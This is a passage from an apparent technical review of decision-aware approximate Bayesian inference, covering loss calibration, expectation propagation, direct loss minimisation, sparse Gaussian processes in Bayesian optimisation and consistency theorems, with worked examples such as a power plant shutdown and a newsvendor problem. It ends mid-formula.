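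The corrected network also had higher accuracy and a better log-likelihood on the test labels. Part of this improvement follows from the formula for r. As calculated earlier, a network trained on half-corrupted labels assigns a probability of about 0.55 to "7" when shown a clear image of a 7. With M = 1, the linearised correction raises this to 0.77, which improves the log-likelihood because the test labels are clean. This correction would not fix the decision for the example's unclear image, where the flattened probabilities led the user to pick "3" over the correct "7", and a free correction would become more confident in "3".

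The last experiment uses the CamVid street scenes and losses modelled on those of 2018, except that confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist now has a loss of 0.2 instead of 0. The corrected network's predictions overlapped more with the true car, pedestrian and cyclist regions than those of the samplers, a class-weighted network and the 2018 dropout method, and they also had the highest average overlap across all classes. Vadera and colleagues do not report decision loss for this task, so the comparison does not show how much the correction reduced it.

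In this comparison, Vadera and colleagues used the 2018 method to fine-tune an existing network for only 1,000 steps, while they trained the student and the correction for 15,000 steps each. The correction was much faster at test time than averaging many sampled networks because it needs only one pass through a network.

### Where the gains could come from

If free corrections leave decisions unchanged, the measured gains must come from some departure from that ideal. One possible source is the network, which uses the same weights for all inputs. It therefore tends to give similar inputs similar outputs, which can average out errors that differ between them. Suppose four similar patients all have an exact risk of 0.08, but an approximation based on a few samples gives them 0.03, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.16. The first patient goes untreated. If a student network trained on these predictions with cross-entropy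 cannot tell the four apart, it outputs their average, 0.0875, and all four receive treatment. Training needs no utility function to produce this improvement. If the approximation underestimated the risk of all four, averaging would not help.

Distillation may have a separate benefit. The calibration data contained ten randomly rotated copies of every original image for the referral task, and images with random noise added to the pixels for the corrupted-label task. The student and the corrected network therefore learned to give stable predictions under small changes to the input. Training for this stability is a well-known way to improve accuracy, which is consistent with the finding that accuracy rose along with decision quality.

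The starting point could also matter, because once the algorithm has chosen a decision, it can keep choosing it. Vadera and colleagues describe starting the correction from the student's weights in one version of the referral experiment. Linearisation is less likely to have lowered costs, because it moves the joint optimum away from the best decision under p̂.

A control could separate these explanations. It would train the second network in the same way and for equally long, but without the decision cost, and then choose decisions by expected cost. Vadera and colleagues do not report this control. If the control did as well as the full method, the benefit would come from smoothing and extra training. The speed advantage does not depend on the correction, because the student also needs only one pass. The student is also easier to use when costs change, because a user can apply new costs to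 its probabilities immediately, while the corrected network must be retrained for each cost function.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues' method does not face the same puzzle, because it uses observed outcomes, which can show that a recommended decision was bad. It therefore needs labelled data and can overfit to them. Vadera and colleagues consider it hard to apply to large networks. Besides these data, its simpler version needs only samples from the predictive distribution, but the version with resampled datasets requires fitting the approximation five more times.

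### Sampling until the decision is settled

Users who average sampled predictions usually draw the same number of samples for every input. *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) describes a method that varies this number with the difficulty of the decision. After each sample, the method updates a lower and an upper bound on the average probability of every class. The bounds are designed to all hold after every sample with a probability of at least 95%, so checking them repeatedly does not invalidate them. Sampling stops when the lower bound for the leading class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others. A second rule stops sampling when the bounds show whether any class reaches a given probability threshold.

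They tested the first rule on 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with a Laplace approximation and a limit of 200 samples. They used the label from a separate run of 1,000 samples as the reference.

| Samples per image | Agreement with the reference (%) | Time per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 30, fixed | 98.4 | 0.125 |
| 136, fixed | 99.8 | 0.566 |
| 200, fixed | 99.8 | 0.813 |
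| 48.6 on average, adaptive | 99.8 | 0.253 |

The adaptive rule settled the label for 89.9% of the images, and all of these labels matched the reference. In most of the rest, the top classes had similar probabilities, so picking the second-best label loses little if all mistakes are equally bad. The method should also work when some mistakes are worse than others. The expected utility of a decision is a weighted sum of the class probabilities, so bounds on the probabilities also bound the difference in expected utility between two decisions.

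The guarantee applies to the average under q, not under the exact posterior. If the probability for the patient in the earlier example is 0.03 under q, drawing more samples will increase confidence that it is below 0.05, and the doctor will withhold a treatment that would be the right choice under the exact posterior.

### Reweighting samples for a risky decision

Importance weights can correct q itself, as long as q covers the regions where the posterior has mass. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, use them when choosing the best time to take a measurement before a decision, such as setting quarantine rates in an epidemic or the dose of a drug. They fit a variational approximation q without considering the decision, draw samples from it, and weight each sample by the ratio of its posterior density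 to its density under q. The unknown evidence cancels when they rescale the weights to add up to one.

Go and colleagues then use the weighted samples to choose a decision that meets one of three safety requirements. The first is that the decision be safe at the average parameter values. The second is that it be safe with a required probability. To ensure this, they keep enough samples to make up that share of the total weight and require the decision to be safe for all of them. The third limits the average violation in the worst cases. All three can use the same weighted samples, so changing the attitude to risk requires a new decision but no new inference.

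Reweighting fails when q rarely produces samples from the region that matters. Suppose q gives the smaller group of networks in the patient example a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Go and colleagues draw 40 samples for each simulated dataset. With that many samples, there is a 67% chance that none comes from this group. The estimated risk then stays at 0.03, and the doctor withholds treatment. If exactly one sample comes from the group, it receives 22% of the total weight, and the estimate rises to 0.14. Go and colleagues acknowledge that a poor variational posterior can still lead to worse decisions.

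Their models have few unknown parameters, and the approach is hard to extend to a network's weights. Suppose 1,000 weights are independent under the posterior, and q has the right means but variances that are all 10% too small. The importance weights then vary so much that about 500 draws from q are worth one draw from the posterior. The 2018 segmentation network has 5,467,500 parameters, so no feasible number of draws would be enough.

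## Tests that found little or no gain, and later positive results, 2022 to 2026

Two papers from 2022 tested other ways of building the later task into inference. Morais and Pillow combined loss calibration with expectation propagation, which had beaten loss calibration in 2011, and found no significant benefit. Wei and Khardon trained Bayesian neural networks on the loss they used for testing, and these did no better than networks trained with the ELBO and usually did worse. Papers from 2024 and 2026 report gains, but for other kinds of model, namely Gaussian processes that guide a search and forecasting networks with a single value for each weight.

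### The utility as one more factor

Expectation propagation relies on the posterior being a product of the prior and one likelihood factor for each training point. It replaces every likelihood factor with a simpler one of Gaussian shape, so that the whole product q is Gaussian. It then improves the simple factors one at a time:

1. Divide q by the simple factor for one training point, which removes that point's influence.
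2. Multiply the result by the exact factor, and find the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as this product.
3. Divide the new Gaussian by the distribution from step 1. The quotient is the point's new simple factor.

The algorithm cycles through the points until the factors stop changing. Convergence is not guaranteed, but the method usually works well in practice.

The expected utility of a decision is an integral over the same product multiplied by the utility ũ(θ, h), so Morais and Pillow treat the utility as an extra factor and approximate it in the same three steps. Before each update of this factor, the algorithm removes it from q and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under the remaining distribution. Maximising expected utility is the ordinary decision rule, whereas the M-step of loss-EM maximises expected log-utility. The utility factor stays in q while the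 algorithm refits the other factors, so it affects how the Gaussian represents every data point.

Morais and Pillow's reactor problem, in which only calibrated expectation propagation shut the plant down, uses temperature readings that are half signal and half noise, which can produce a posterior with two peaks. Their choice of utilities helps to explain this success. Suppose q without the utility factor has mean m and standard deviation s, and the current decision has utility L below the critical temperature τ and H above it. Step 2 then moves the mean to

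m + s (H − L) φ(z) / Z, where z = (τ − m)/s

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density and Z is the expected utility of the decision. If shutting down has the same utility at every temperature, H equals L and the mean does not move. Morais and Pillow instead assigned the highest utility to shutting down during a meltdown.

The difference matters in the earlier numerical example, where the Gaussian with the posterior's mean and variance is centred on 310 degrees and gives a 0.013 probability of exceeding 380. With M = 100, shutting down has a utility of 95 at every temperature, so calibration changes nothing and the operator leaves the plant on. Subtracting 85 from the utilities of both decisions at safe temperatures cannot change which decision is better, because the gap between their utilities stays the same at every temperature. But shutting down then has a utility of 10 at safe temperatures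 and 95 at dangerous ones. If the current decision is "off", the update moves the mean to 318 and widens the standard deviation from 31.6 to 38.9. The probability of exceeding 380 degrees rises to 0.056, just above the threshold of 0.05, and the operator shuts the plant down.

Adding any amount that depends only on the true state to the utility, as the utility offset does, can change the calibrated approximation without changing the Bayes decision. The result also depends on the starting decision. In this simplified example, the fit without the utility factor still gives a probability of 0.013, so an algorithm that picked the decision from that fit would switch back to "on".

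### Gaussian process classification again

Morais and Pillow also repeated the 2011 classification experiment with variational inference in place of the Laplace approximation. They again used 15 training inputs, 1,000 test inputs and five thresholds from 0.5 down to 0.05, and averaged over 20 datasets. The table gives regret, again as a fraction of the largest possible regret, for test inputs from the same range as the training inputs.

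| Threshold | Variational inference | Calibrated variational inference | Expectation propagation | Calibrated expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05001 | 0.05008 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| 0.43 | 0.05235 | 0.05242 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
| 0.33 | 0.05379 | 0.05378 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |
| 0.20 | 0.05651 | 0.05653 | 0.00010 | 0.00006 |
| 0.05 | 0.08537 | 0.08537 | 0.00137 | 0.00180 |

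With symmetric utilities, variational inference had more than 800 times the regret of expectation propagation, and at the most extreme threshold it still had about 60 times as much.

Morais and Pillow ran ten more conditions with test inputs shifted to the right. Across all 15 conditions, loss calibration lowered the regret of expectation propagation in six and raised it in eight. It lowered the regret of variational inference in three, by at most 0.00003. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares methods on the same datasets, showed no significant difference between either method and its calibrated version after correction for multiple comparisons.

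Expectation propagation's regret was already close to zero, so the lack of a significant effect is unsurprising. The result for variational inference is stronger evidence against calibration, because its regret ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 and calibration corrected almost none of it.

Both methods produce a Gaussian, so the Gaussian restriction cannot explain the gap between them. Only the sign of the mean matters at a threshold of 0.5, so variational inference must have got the sign wrong for a substantial share of the test inputs. Either minimising KL(q || p) or unfinished optimisation could have caused this, and the experiment does not separate the two.

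### Training on the test loss

Whereas loss calibration scores decisions with the model's own probabilities, direct loss minimisation uses the recorded outcomes. Wei and Khardon (2022), in *On the Performance of Direct Loss Minimization for Bayesian Neural Networks*, minimise

Σ −log E_q[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)] + η KL(q || prior), summed over the training examples i

where yᵢ is the recorded label and η sets the strength of the divergence term. The loss in the first term is the negative log of the averaged prediction, called log loss, which is also how they score the network on test data. The negative ELBO has the same form with η = 1, except that it takes the logarithm before averaging.

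Suppose q contains two equally probable networks, one giving the recorded label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average prediction is 0.5, so the loss under direct loss minimisation is −log 0.5 = 0.69. The ELBO averages the two networks' losses, 0.11 and 2.30, and gets 1.20, the same as if both networks had given a probability of 0.3. Unlike direct loss minimisation, the ELBO therefore penalises disagreement between networks even when their average prediction is good.

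Direct loss minimisation replaces the likelihood term, which the 2018 objective keeps. It therefore chooses q to predict well rather than to approximate the posterior, and penalises divergence from the prior to guard against overfitting.

In principle, the same approach works for other losses. Wei, Sheth and Khardon (2020), in *Direct Loss Minimization for Sparse Gaussian Processes*, derive it for squared error, where the first term becomes the squared difference between the mean prediction and the recorded outcome. This direct loss depends on the outcome and ignores the variance of the model's predictions, which makes it nearly the opposite of the linearised calibration penalty from 2019.

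### Success with sparse Gaussian processes

Wei and colleagues applied direct loss minimisation to sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a large dataset with a small number of inducing points. They tested regression, classification and count prediction. Direct loss minimisation predicted as well as the ELBO in some cases and significantly better in others, even when the weight on the ELBO's divergence term was tuned.

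The regression formulas show where an improvement can come from. Let r be the difference between an outcome and the mean prediction, v the variance of the prediction under q, and σ² the noise variance. Leaving out constants, the losses for one data point are

ELBO: r²/(2σ²) + v/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Direct: r²/(2(v + σ²)) + ½ log(v + σ²)

The ELBO's data term improves as v shrinks, whatever the error r. The direct loss is lowest when v plus the noise variance σ² equals r². If the noise variance is 1 and the prediction is wrong by 3, the direct loss is lowest at v = 8, while the ELBO's data term is best at v = 0. Training on the direct loss can therefore correct an overconfident approximation by widening its predictions where the recorded errors are large.

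Both losses have exact formulas in this case. For counts, the direct loss requires sampling, and the usual estimate is biased for the same reason as in the 2019 method. Wei and colleagues proved that training can converge despite this bias if it uses enough samples. They also devised an unbiased estimator, but the biased one gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computing time.

### Failure with Bayesian neural networks

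Wei and Khardon then tried the method on image classifiers and presented the results at the workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and PreResNet-20, a 20-layer network with connections that skip layers. They trained both with mean-field Gaussians on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN for 500 passes through the data, with five sampled networks per estimate.

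Direct loss minimisation gave a higher test log loss than training on the ELBO in most experiments and about the same loss in a few. It never gave a lower one. Training on the ELBO often reached a lower value of the direct objective than training on the direct objective itself, so part of the problem was optimisation.

Wei and Khardon started training from the ELBO's solution to find out whether it had previously stopped at a poor local optimum. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, this lowered the direct objective slightly but raised the test loss. The objective fell only because the divergence term did, while the loss on the training data increased. On CIFAR-100, the new starting point did not lower the direct objective below the ELBO's value.

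Wei and Khardon also examined settings between the two solutions by gradually moving all the means and variances from one to the other. Along these paths, the ELBO objective rose and fell with the test loss, but the direct objective sometimes moved the opposite way. They conclude that the direct objective is hard to optimise for neural networks and overfits.

Three changes helped direct loss minimisation, but the original ELBO still performed better. The first replaces each probability p in the training loss with 0.999p + 0.001, so that a single badly predicted image cannot dominate. The second limits the size of the mean weights, and the third learns the prior's settings from the data. The first and third improved direct loss minimisation in some tests, and the second brought it closer to the ELBO.

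The weight η on the divergence term may have put direct loss minimisation at a disadvantage. Wei and Khardon fixed η at 0.1 for both methods because the full divergence term gave poor results in networks with millions of weights. The direct loss is never larger than the ELBO's loss, so the same η regularises it more strongly in relative terms. They argue from the experiments with limited weights that no other η would have reversed the result. However, they tuned η in their 2020 work with Gaussian processes, and a direct search over it here would have been more convincing. For the ELBO, setting η to 0.1 is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the tenth power, so the ELBO method, which performed better, did not approximate the ordinary posterior either.

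Wei and Khardon review other experiments with Bayesian networks, which gave mixed results. Dusenberry and colleagues found in 2020 that the direct objective did worse than the ELBO in networks with a compact form of weight uncertainty. Morningstar and colleagues found in 2022 that the direct objective did better when the model was clearly wrong, for instance when a network predicted the pixels in the lower half of an image as if they were independent.

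None of this tests asymmetric costs, because log loss measures the probability given to the recorded label and has no decision threshold. But the failure shows that training can fail even when it uses recorded outcomes and the right test loss.

### A cost ratio of 99 to 1

*Misaligned by Design*, by Autor, Caplin and colleagues, tested ordinary deep networks, which have no distribution over weights, on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. A weighted loss counted a missed case 99 times as much as a false alarm. One method trained the network on this loss, and the other trained it on the unweighted loss and adjusted its probabilities afterwards. On the weighted loss, the second method did better after every pass through the data and in each of five runs. It also did better with transformers, a newer type of network, on CIFAR images.

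The explanation is that a weighted loss can be useful for choosing a prediction but less useful for learning to tell cases apart. With a weight of 99, the best output is 0.990 for a patient with a 50% risk and 0.999 for one with a 90% risk. Learning to distinguish these patients would hardly change the network's outputs, so the weighted loss provides little training signal for doing so. The unweighted loss provides more, and the image features the network learns as a result may also help with other patients.

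Both patients are far above the treatment threshold of 0.01, so confusing them would not by itself cause a wrong decision. The weighted log loss in this experiment also varies smoothly with the predicted probabilities rather than counting harmful mistakes. Still, the result shows that training with the user's losses does not always give better results, even by the user's own measure.

### Forecasts trained with a decision cost

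Raeth and Ludwig report a more favourable result for the objective described earlier, which adds the loss from the recommended action to the energy score, a general measure of forecast quality. Their small networks have five hidden layers of 50 units and produce random samples of possible outcomes. One type, a diffusion model, generates each sample by removing noise in 100 steps, while the other, an implicit generative model, turns noise into a sample in a single pass.

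At each training step, the method finds the action with the lowest average loss over the samples and compares it with the recorded outcome. Improving the forecast requires calculating how that action would change if a sample moved slightly. Implicit differentiation gives this change, using the condition that the average loss has zero slope at the best action.

In their wind-power task, an operator in the Norwegian North Sea must commit to a fraction a of full output six hours ahead. The cost is

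−a + λ max(a − P(y), 0)²

where P(y) is the power available at wind speed y and λ sets the penalty for a shortfall. Output rises with the wind up to a maximum, then drops to zero above about 22 metres per second, when turbines shut down for safety. Such shutdowns are rare and expensive to miss.

Suppose λ = 5, and the forecast gives a probability π of a shutdown and otherwise expects full output. The best commitment, as a fraction of full output, is then 0.1/π, capped at 1. At π = 0.2 the operator commits to half. At any π below 0.1 the operator commits to full output, and a small change in the forecast does not change the action. The gradient of the decision cost is therefore zero, even if the true probability of a shutdown is 0.2 and committing to half would be much better. Only the energy score can then correct the forecast.

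The diffusion model's largest gains were at high wind speeds. The observed wind exceeded 20 metres per second in 105 of the 1,409 test cases. In those cases, with λ = 5 and a weight of 0.9 on the decision cost, the energy score improved by 12%, the decision cost improved by 11%, and the average gap between predicted and actual cost fell by 22%. Forecasts became worse at the wind speeds that give full output, and the decision cost over all cases stayed about the same.

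The lack of a clear gain overall is more informative than the gains at high wind speeds, because selecting cases by what later happened favours any forecast that gives more probability to that outcome. A forecaster who always predicted a shutdown would have the lowest cost on days when one occurred. The training could therefore have moved errors from one kind of day to another. Predicted cost did match actual cost more closely over the whole test set, which helps an operator budget for losses.

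In the second real task, a user in Berlin decides a day ahead how much to protect against frost. The implicit generative model's decision cost again stayed mostly flat, while the gap between predicted and actual cost fell by about 15% in the best setting. The diffusion model already predicted frosts that were too cold, and adding the decision cost did not correct this. The model's energy score worsened steadily as the weight on the decision cost grew. Raeth and Ludwig have no complete explanation, but they suggest that the samples may have been too far from the freezing point for the decision cost to have a useful gradient.

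### Choosing the next experiment

The clearest reported success is in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the input that maximises a function, such as the quality score of a molecule. In each round, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, uses it to predict the function, and picks the next input by expected utility. A common utility is improvement, the amount by which a new result exceeds the best so far, or zero if it does not.

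Long searches need sparse Gaussian processes. The ELBO fits their inducing points to all past results, including those in regions where no improvement is likely. Maus, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Approximation-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, instead choose the approximation q and the next input x together by maximising

ELBO(q) + E_q[log u(x, f)]

where f is the unknown function. This is the 2011 bound with the next input as the decision. In a one-dimensional illustration with only four inducing points, the standard fit put the highest expected improvement in the wrong place. The joint fit chose an input much closer to the choice of an exact Gaussian process.

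Improvement is often zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Maus and colleagues therefore replace the improvement with softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), where t is the new value minus the best so far. They prefer this to adding a constant, which would need tuning and would loosen the bound. But the scale of the function's values then matters in the way the constant would have. If differences in value are around 0.1, softplus gives a utility of 0.693 for no improvement and 0.744 for an improvement of 0.1, so the utility term has little influence. Multiplying all values by 100 would make its influence much stronger.

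They tested the method on eight tasks, with 20 runs each. The tasks include landing a simulated spacecraft, steering a rover around obstacles by adjusting 60 numbers, and four molecular design problems with 256 adjustable numbers and searches that ran to 80,000 evaluations. With the same number of evaluations, the calibrated method almost always found better results than the standard sparse Gaussian process, and it often needed only a small fraction as many to reach the same score. It also beat a method that chooses inducing points for Bayesian optimisation.

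It is less clear that the gains came from a better approximation of the posterior. Maus and colleagues repeated some tests with 1,024 inducing points instead of 100. The extra points had little effect on either method, and the calibrated one stayed ahead. If a shortage of inducing points had caused the poor choices, adding more should have helped the standard method and narrowed the gap.

Other differences between the two methods could contribute. The utility term also adjusts the Gaussian process's settings, such as how quickly the function varies, so it changes the model as well as the approximation. Recalibrating everything worked clearly better than recalibrating any one part on one molecular task, but on the DNA task recalibrating q alone worked about as well as recalibrating everything. Softplus also leads to slightly more exploration than ordinary improvement, which the baselines used.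 A standard fit with softplus as its utility would show how much the choice of utility matters.

The utility term's influence is also uncertain. The bound contains one utility term and up to 80,000 likelihood terms, one for each past result, so the utility should have a tiny influence. But the printed algorithm updates q with batches of 32 results and does not scale their likelihood up to the full dataset. If the code does the same, the utility has up to 2,500 times the influence the bound would give it.

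The method also takes more computing time, because each round first needs a complete standard fit. At the stated one or two days per run, the runs take about 2,680 days in total on a graphics processor, although the paper gives the total in hours. When each evaluation is a laboratory experiment, needing fewer evaluations easily justifies the extra computing time.

### Where the gains appeared

Additional experiments by Raeth and Ludwig suggest that adding the decision cost to training helps only when ordinary training leaves errors that affect the decision. In a synthetic task, outcomes fall into two groups, one of them costly. With 1,600 training examples, training on the energy score alone gave the costly group too little probability, and adding the decision cost largely corrected this. As the training data increased from 400 to 12,800 examples, the reduction in decision cost shrank, and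 it disappeared at the largest size.

A second test compared training with a flawed and a corrected estimate of the energy score. The flawed estimate, which is in common use, understates the spread of the samples, by 10% with the ten samples used here, and so makes the trained forecasts too narrow. With this estimate, including the decision cost in training improved the implicit generative model's actions at high wind speeds for all three shortfall penalties. With the corrected estimate, it improved them only for the largest penalty. When the decision cost was weighted heavily, both versions reached nearly the same decision quality. Correcting the estimate, which requires no knowledge of the user's costs, therefore achieved much of what decision-aware training could. The advantage of expectation propagation over calibrated variational inference follows the same pattern.

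Loss calibration may not improve decisions even when errors in the approximation affect them, as Morais and Pillow showed with calibrated variational inference. Feedback from real outcomes, which the 2018 penalty lacks, seems to help. Raeth and Ludwig include the recorded outcome in the decision loss. The utility term of Maus and colleagues contains no outcome, but their search evaluates the chosen input immediately. If the approximation overestimated that input's value, the next fit includes the lower observed value.

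Direct loss minimisation failed on image classifiers, which shows that feedback has limits too. That method replaces the likelihood term and must estimate its loss by sampling entire networks. Raeth and Ludwig keep a complete measure of forecast quality alongside the decision cost, and their networks have no uncertain weights to sample. The sparse Gaussian processes have uncertain function values, but the prediction at any one input is a one-dimensional Gaussian, so averages over q can be computed exactly or with little computation.

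These papers do not test a deep Bayesian network trained on recorded outcomes with asymmetric costs. Training one would run into the same problem as minimising regret directly in the power-plant example, where small changes in q usually left the decision unchanged. It would need a smooth substitute for the cost that rises as the prediction approaches the wrong side of the threshold, and the user would have to choose how smooth to make it.

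## What theory guarantees, 2019 to 2026

Theory has not established when loss calibration should help. Between 2019 and 2023, Prateek Jaiswal, Harsha Honnappa and Vinayak Rao proved that decisions from loss-calibrated variational inference approach the best possible ones as data accumulate. They proved the same for ordinary variational inference, so the result gives no reason to prefer either. Plummer's 2026 theory treats the posterior as fixed and measures how much an approximation would have to change to produce a different decision.

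### One objective for ordinary and calibrated inference

Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, derive both methods from a cautious version of expected loss. Let L(θ, h) be the loss of decision h when the parameters are θ, averaged over outcomes. The usual criterion averages L over the posterior p. The cautious one is

(1/s) log E_p[exp(s L(θ, h))]

where the positive number s sets the degree of caution. As s approaches zero, the criterion becomes the ordinary expected loss, and as s grows without limit, it approaches the worst possible loss. Suppose a power plant is hot with probability 0.04, running it when hot has a loss of 100, running it when safe has no loss, and shutting it down has a loss of 5. The expected loss of running it is 4, so the Bayes decision is to run it. With s = 0.01, the cautious criterion is 6.6 for running and 5 for shutting down,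 so the operator shuts it down.

A standard identity, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, turns this criterion into an optimisation over distributions:

max over q of { E_q[L(θ, h)] − KL(q || p)/s }

For each decision, the best q shifts from the posterior towards parameters under which the decision has a high loss, and the divergence term limits this shift. If q must come from a variational family, the maximum over that family is a lower bound on the criterion. The user then picks the decision with the smallest bound.

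Ordinary variational inference is the limit as s approaches zero. The divergence term then dominates, q becomes the standard fit, and the user minimises expected loss under it. The loss-calibrated method sets s = 1 and replaces L with log L. The exponential and the logarithm cancel, leaving log E_p[L(θ, h)], which the Bayes decision minimises. With other settings, the target itself can lead to a more cautious decision than the Bayes decision, as in the plant example.

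This version weights the posterior by a decision's loss instead of its utility, so it can make the right decision for the plant with two temperature peaks, which loss-EM always left running. Suppose that running the plant safely has a loss of 1, since the logarithm needs positive losses. For "on", the best Gaussian now covers the small, dangerous peak and gives a lower bound of about 9.4 on the true expected loss of 10.7. For "off", the best Gaussian covers the large peak and gives a bound of 4.5 on a loss of 5. The bound for "off" is lower, so the operator correctly shuts the plant down.

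Success depends on finding the best Gaussian. If the search for "on" stops at the large peak, its bound is only 0.9, and the operator runs the plant.

Minimising a lower bound on a loss can also lead to a poor decision even when the search succeeds, because the bound may be looser for one decision than for another. Suppose a plant can be run or shut down, and the posterior has ten equally probable peaks, so far apart that the best Gaussian covers only one. Shutting down has a loss of 20 everywhere, while running has a loss of 100 at one peak and 1 at the others. Running is better, with an expected loss of 10.9 rather than 20. But the bounds are 20 × 0.1 = 2 for shutting down and 100 × 0.1 = 10 for running, so minimising the bound leads to a shutdown, at a regret of 9.1. An ordinary fit would usually cover one of the nine harmless peaks and lead to the right decision.

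### The bound on the optimality gap

Jaiswal and colleagues compare each method's decision with h*, the decision that would be best if the true parameters were known. They call the difference the optimality gap. It is not the same as regret, which takes the exact posterior as its reference, because even the Bayes decision differs from h* when data are limited. Under their assumptions, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/τ:

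distance from h* ≤ [ (2τ/C) √(M(ε_n² + η_n)) ]^(1/δ)

Here n is the number of observations, and M is a constant that depends on the model, the prior and the loss. C and δ describe how fast the loss rises away from h*. They refer to the expected loss for the ordinary method, with δ = 2 if it rises quadratically, and to the logarithm of the loss for the calibrated method. The term ε_n² reflects how quickly the exact posterior concentrates on the truth.

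The approximation affects the guarantee through η_n, which for ordinary variational inference is the smallest average divergence KL(q || p) that the variational family can achieve, divided by n. Dividing by n makes the guarantee possible. For two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the best mean-field fit has a divergence of 0.83 from the posterior, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. This divergence contributes 0.0083 to η_n with 100 observations and 0.000083 with 10,000. Decisions improve because the posterior narrows, even though the approximation misrepresents its shape as badly as before.

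For the calibrated method, η_n also contains the expected log-loss. Jaiswal and colleagues note that this can make η_n larger or smaller than for ordinary inference. Since both results are upper bounds on the gap, a smaller η_n for the calibrated method would not prove that its decisions are better.

Jaiswal and colleagues illustrate the bound with a newsvendor who must choose how many newspapers to stock without knowing the average demand. The loss is 0.1 for each missed sale and between 0.001 and 0.009 for each unsold newspaper. Demand follows an exponential distribution with a mean of about 1.5, so the best stock is between 3.7 and 6.8, depending on the loss for unsold newspapers. In simulations with 1,000 datasets for each setting, the errors of both methods fell as the data increased. In a companion paper, they report that the median error fell quickly for both.

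The theoretical limit on the stock error falls more slowly. In this problem, ε_n² is 1/n and η_n is at most proportional to (log n)/n, so with quadratic growth in the loss, a hundred times as much data lowers the limit by a factor of only about three. The problem has only one unknown parameter, so there are no correlations between parameters for the approximation to miss.

### Whether a neural network meets the assumptions

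The 2019 theorem assumes that the observations are independent and that the model is correct for some setting of the parameters. The data must be sufficient to distinguish that setting from others that imply different losses. The prior must give enough probability to parameters near the truth and very little to those with extreme losses. The variational family must contain distributions that narrow around the truth quickly enough, and the set of decisions must be bounded. The theorem concerns the best distribution q in the family, but practical algorithms may stop at a local optimum.

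Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2023), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making*, extend the theory to some dependent data and to models with infinitely many parameters. They verify the conditions for newsvendor problems with one or several products and for a Gaussian process classifier, but not for any neural network.

The companion paper shows that q concentrates on a single true parameter. This result does not fit a neural network, which has several true settings of the weights because its hidden units are interchangeable. If the network has an unnecessary unit, the data may also never determine that unit's incoming weights. The bound on the optimality gap is less restrictive because it can measure the difference between two settings by the losses they imply, so that settings with identical predictions count as the same.

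Its size is a greater difficulty. Suppose q is a mean-field Gaussian centred on one true setting, with variances proportional to 1/n. Its divergence from the prior then grows by about half of log n for every weight, so the simplest upper limit on η_n is roughly

(d/2) (log n)/n

for a network with d weights. For the 2018 segmentation network, with 5,467,500 weights, this falls below 1 only at about 48 million independent observations. A better choice of q might give a lower limit, but someone would have to prove it.

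The guarantee holds for a fixed model as the data increase. Coker and colleagues proved that for a fixed dataset, mean-field predictions can revert to the prior as a network becomes wider. Both results can hold for the same kind of network because they take different limits, but practitioners often increase the width and the data together.

The theorem also doesn't cover the objectives that Cobb et al. and Kuśmierczyk et al. used from 2018 on. These objectives have one utility term per training example, so dividing by n does not make the utility's contribution disappear. This is why the network in the three-diagnosis example could keep choosing "healthy" even with unlimited data.

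### What remains open with a fixed amount of data

A guarantee for large samples may not apply to a given dataset. In the two-weight example, the approximation leads the operator to wrongly run a machine that fails when the sum of the weights exceeds 2. Suppose that decision rests on 100 observations. If the posterior variances shrink in proportion to 1/n and the means stay at zero, the probability of failure under the exact posterior falls from 0.152 to the threshold of 0.05 at about 257 observations. Beyond that point, running the machine is the right decision, and the approximation leads to it even though its variance for the sum is still ten times too small. The theorem describes this large-sample case, while loss calibration is meant for cases like the one with 100 observations, where the approximation leads to the wrong decision.

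Calibration has most effect when data are scarce, because in the method of Jaiswal and colleagues the loss acts like a change to the prior. The size of the effect is easy to calculate when the posterior of a single parameter is Gaussian with variance σ²/n and the loss of a decision rises linearly with the parameter, at slope b. The cautious criterion is then

E_p[L(θ, h)] + s b²σ²/(2n)

The second term is the allowance for uncertainty, and ten times as much data makes it ten times smaller. In newsvendor simulations with up to 100 observations, Jaiswal and colleagues likewise found that raising s beyond a certain value made the decision much more cautious when there were few observations, and that this effect weakened as the sample grew.

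An agent that makes repeated decisions may never reach the large-sample regime. In the bandit example of Phan and colleagues, the agent's own choices kept it from learning which arm was better.

### The distance to a different decision

Plummer analyzes the given posterior, whatever the sample size. An approximation is again adequate if its decision has a regret of at most ε. For an inadequate approximation q₀, the repair distance is the smallest KL(q || q₀) over all adequate q. For an adequate q₀, the failure distance is the smallest KL(q || q₀) over all inadequate q. At first, q can be any distribution, not only a member of the variational family.

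For example, let q₀ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, let the posterior mean be 1, and let the loss be squared error. The best decision under q₀ is 0, which has a regret of 1. With a tolerance of 0.25, any decision between 0.5 and 1.5 is acceptable. The cheapest repair keeps the variance and moves the mean to 0.5, so the repair distance is

(1 − √0.25)² / (2 × 1) = 0.125

Reaching the exact decision would require a divergence of 0.5. If the tolerance were 2.25, the decision 0 would already be acceptable and the nearest failure would be at −0.5, so the failure distance would also be 0.125.

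The variance of q₀ affects these distances even though the best decision depends only on its mean. If q₀ had a variance of 0.19, the repair distance would rise from 0.125 to 0.66. An overconfident approximation is thus harder to repair, and for the same reason harder to push from a good decision to a bad one.

In two-class problems where both mistakes are equally costly, the decision changes at a probability of 1/2. If q₀ gives the positive class a probability of η₀, the distance to this boundary is

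kl(1/2 || η₀) = ½ log(0.5/η₀) + ½ log(0.5/(1 − η₀))

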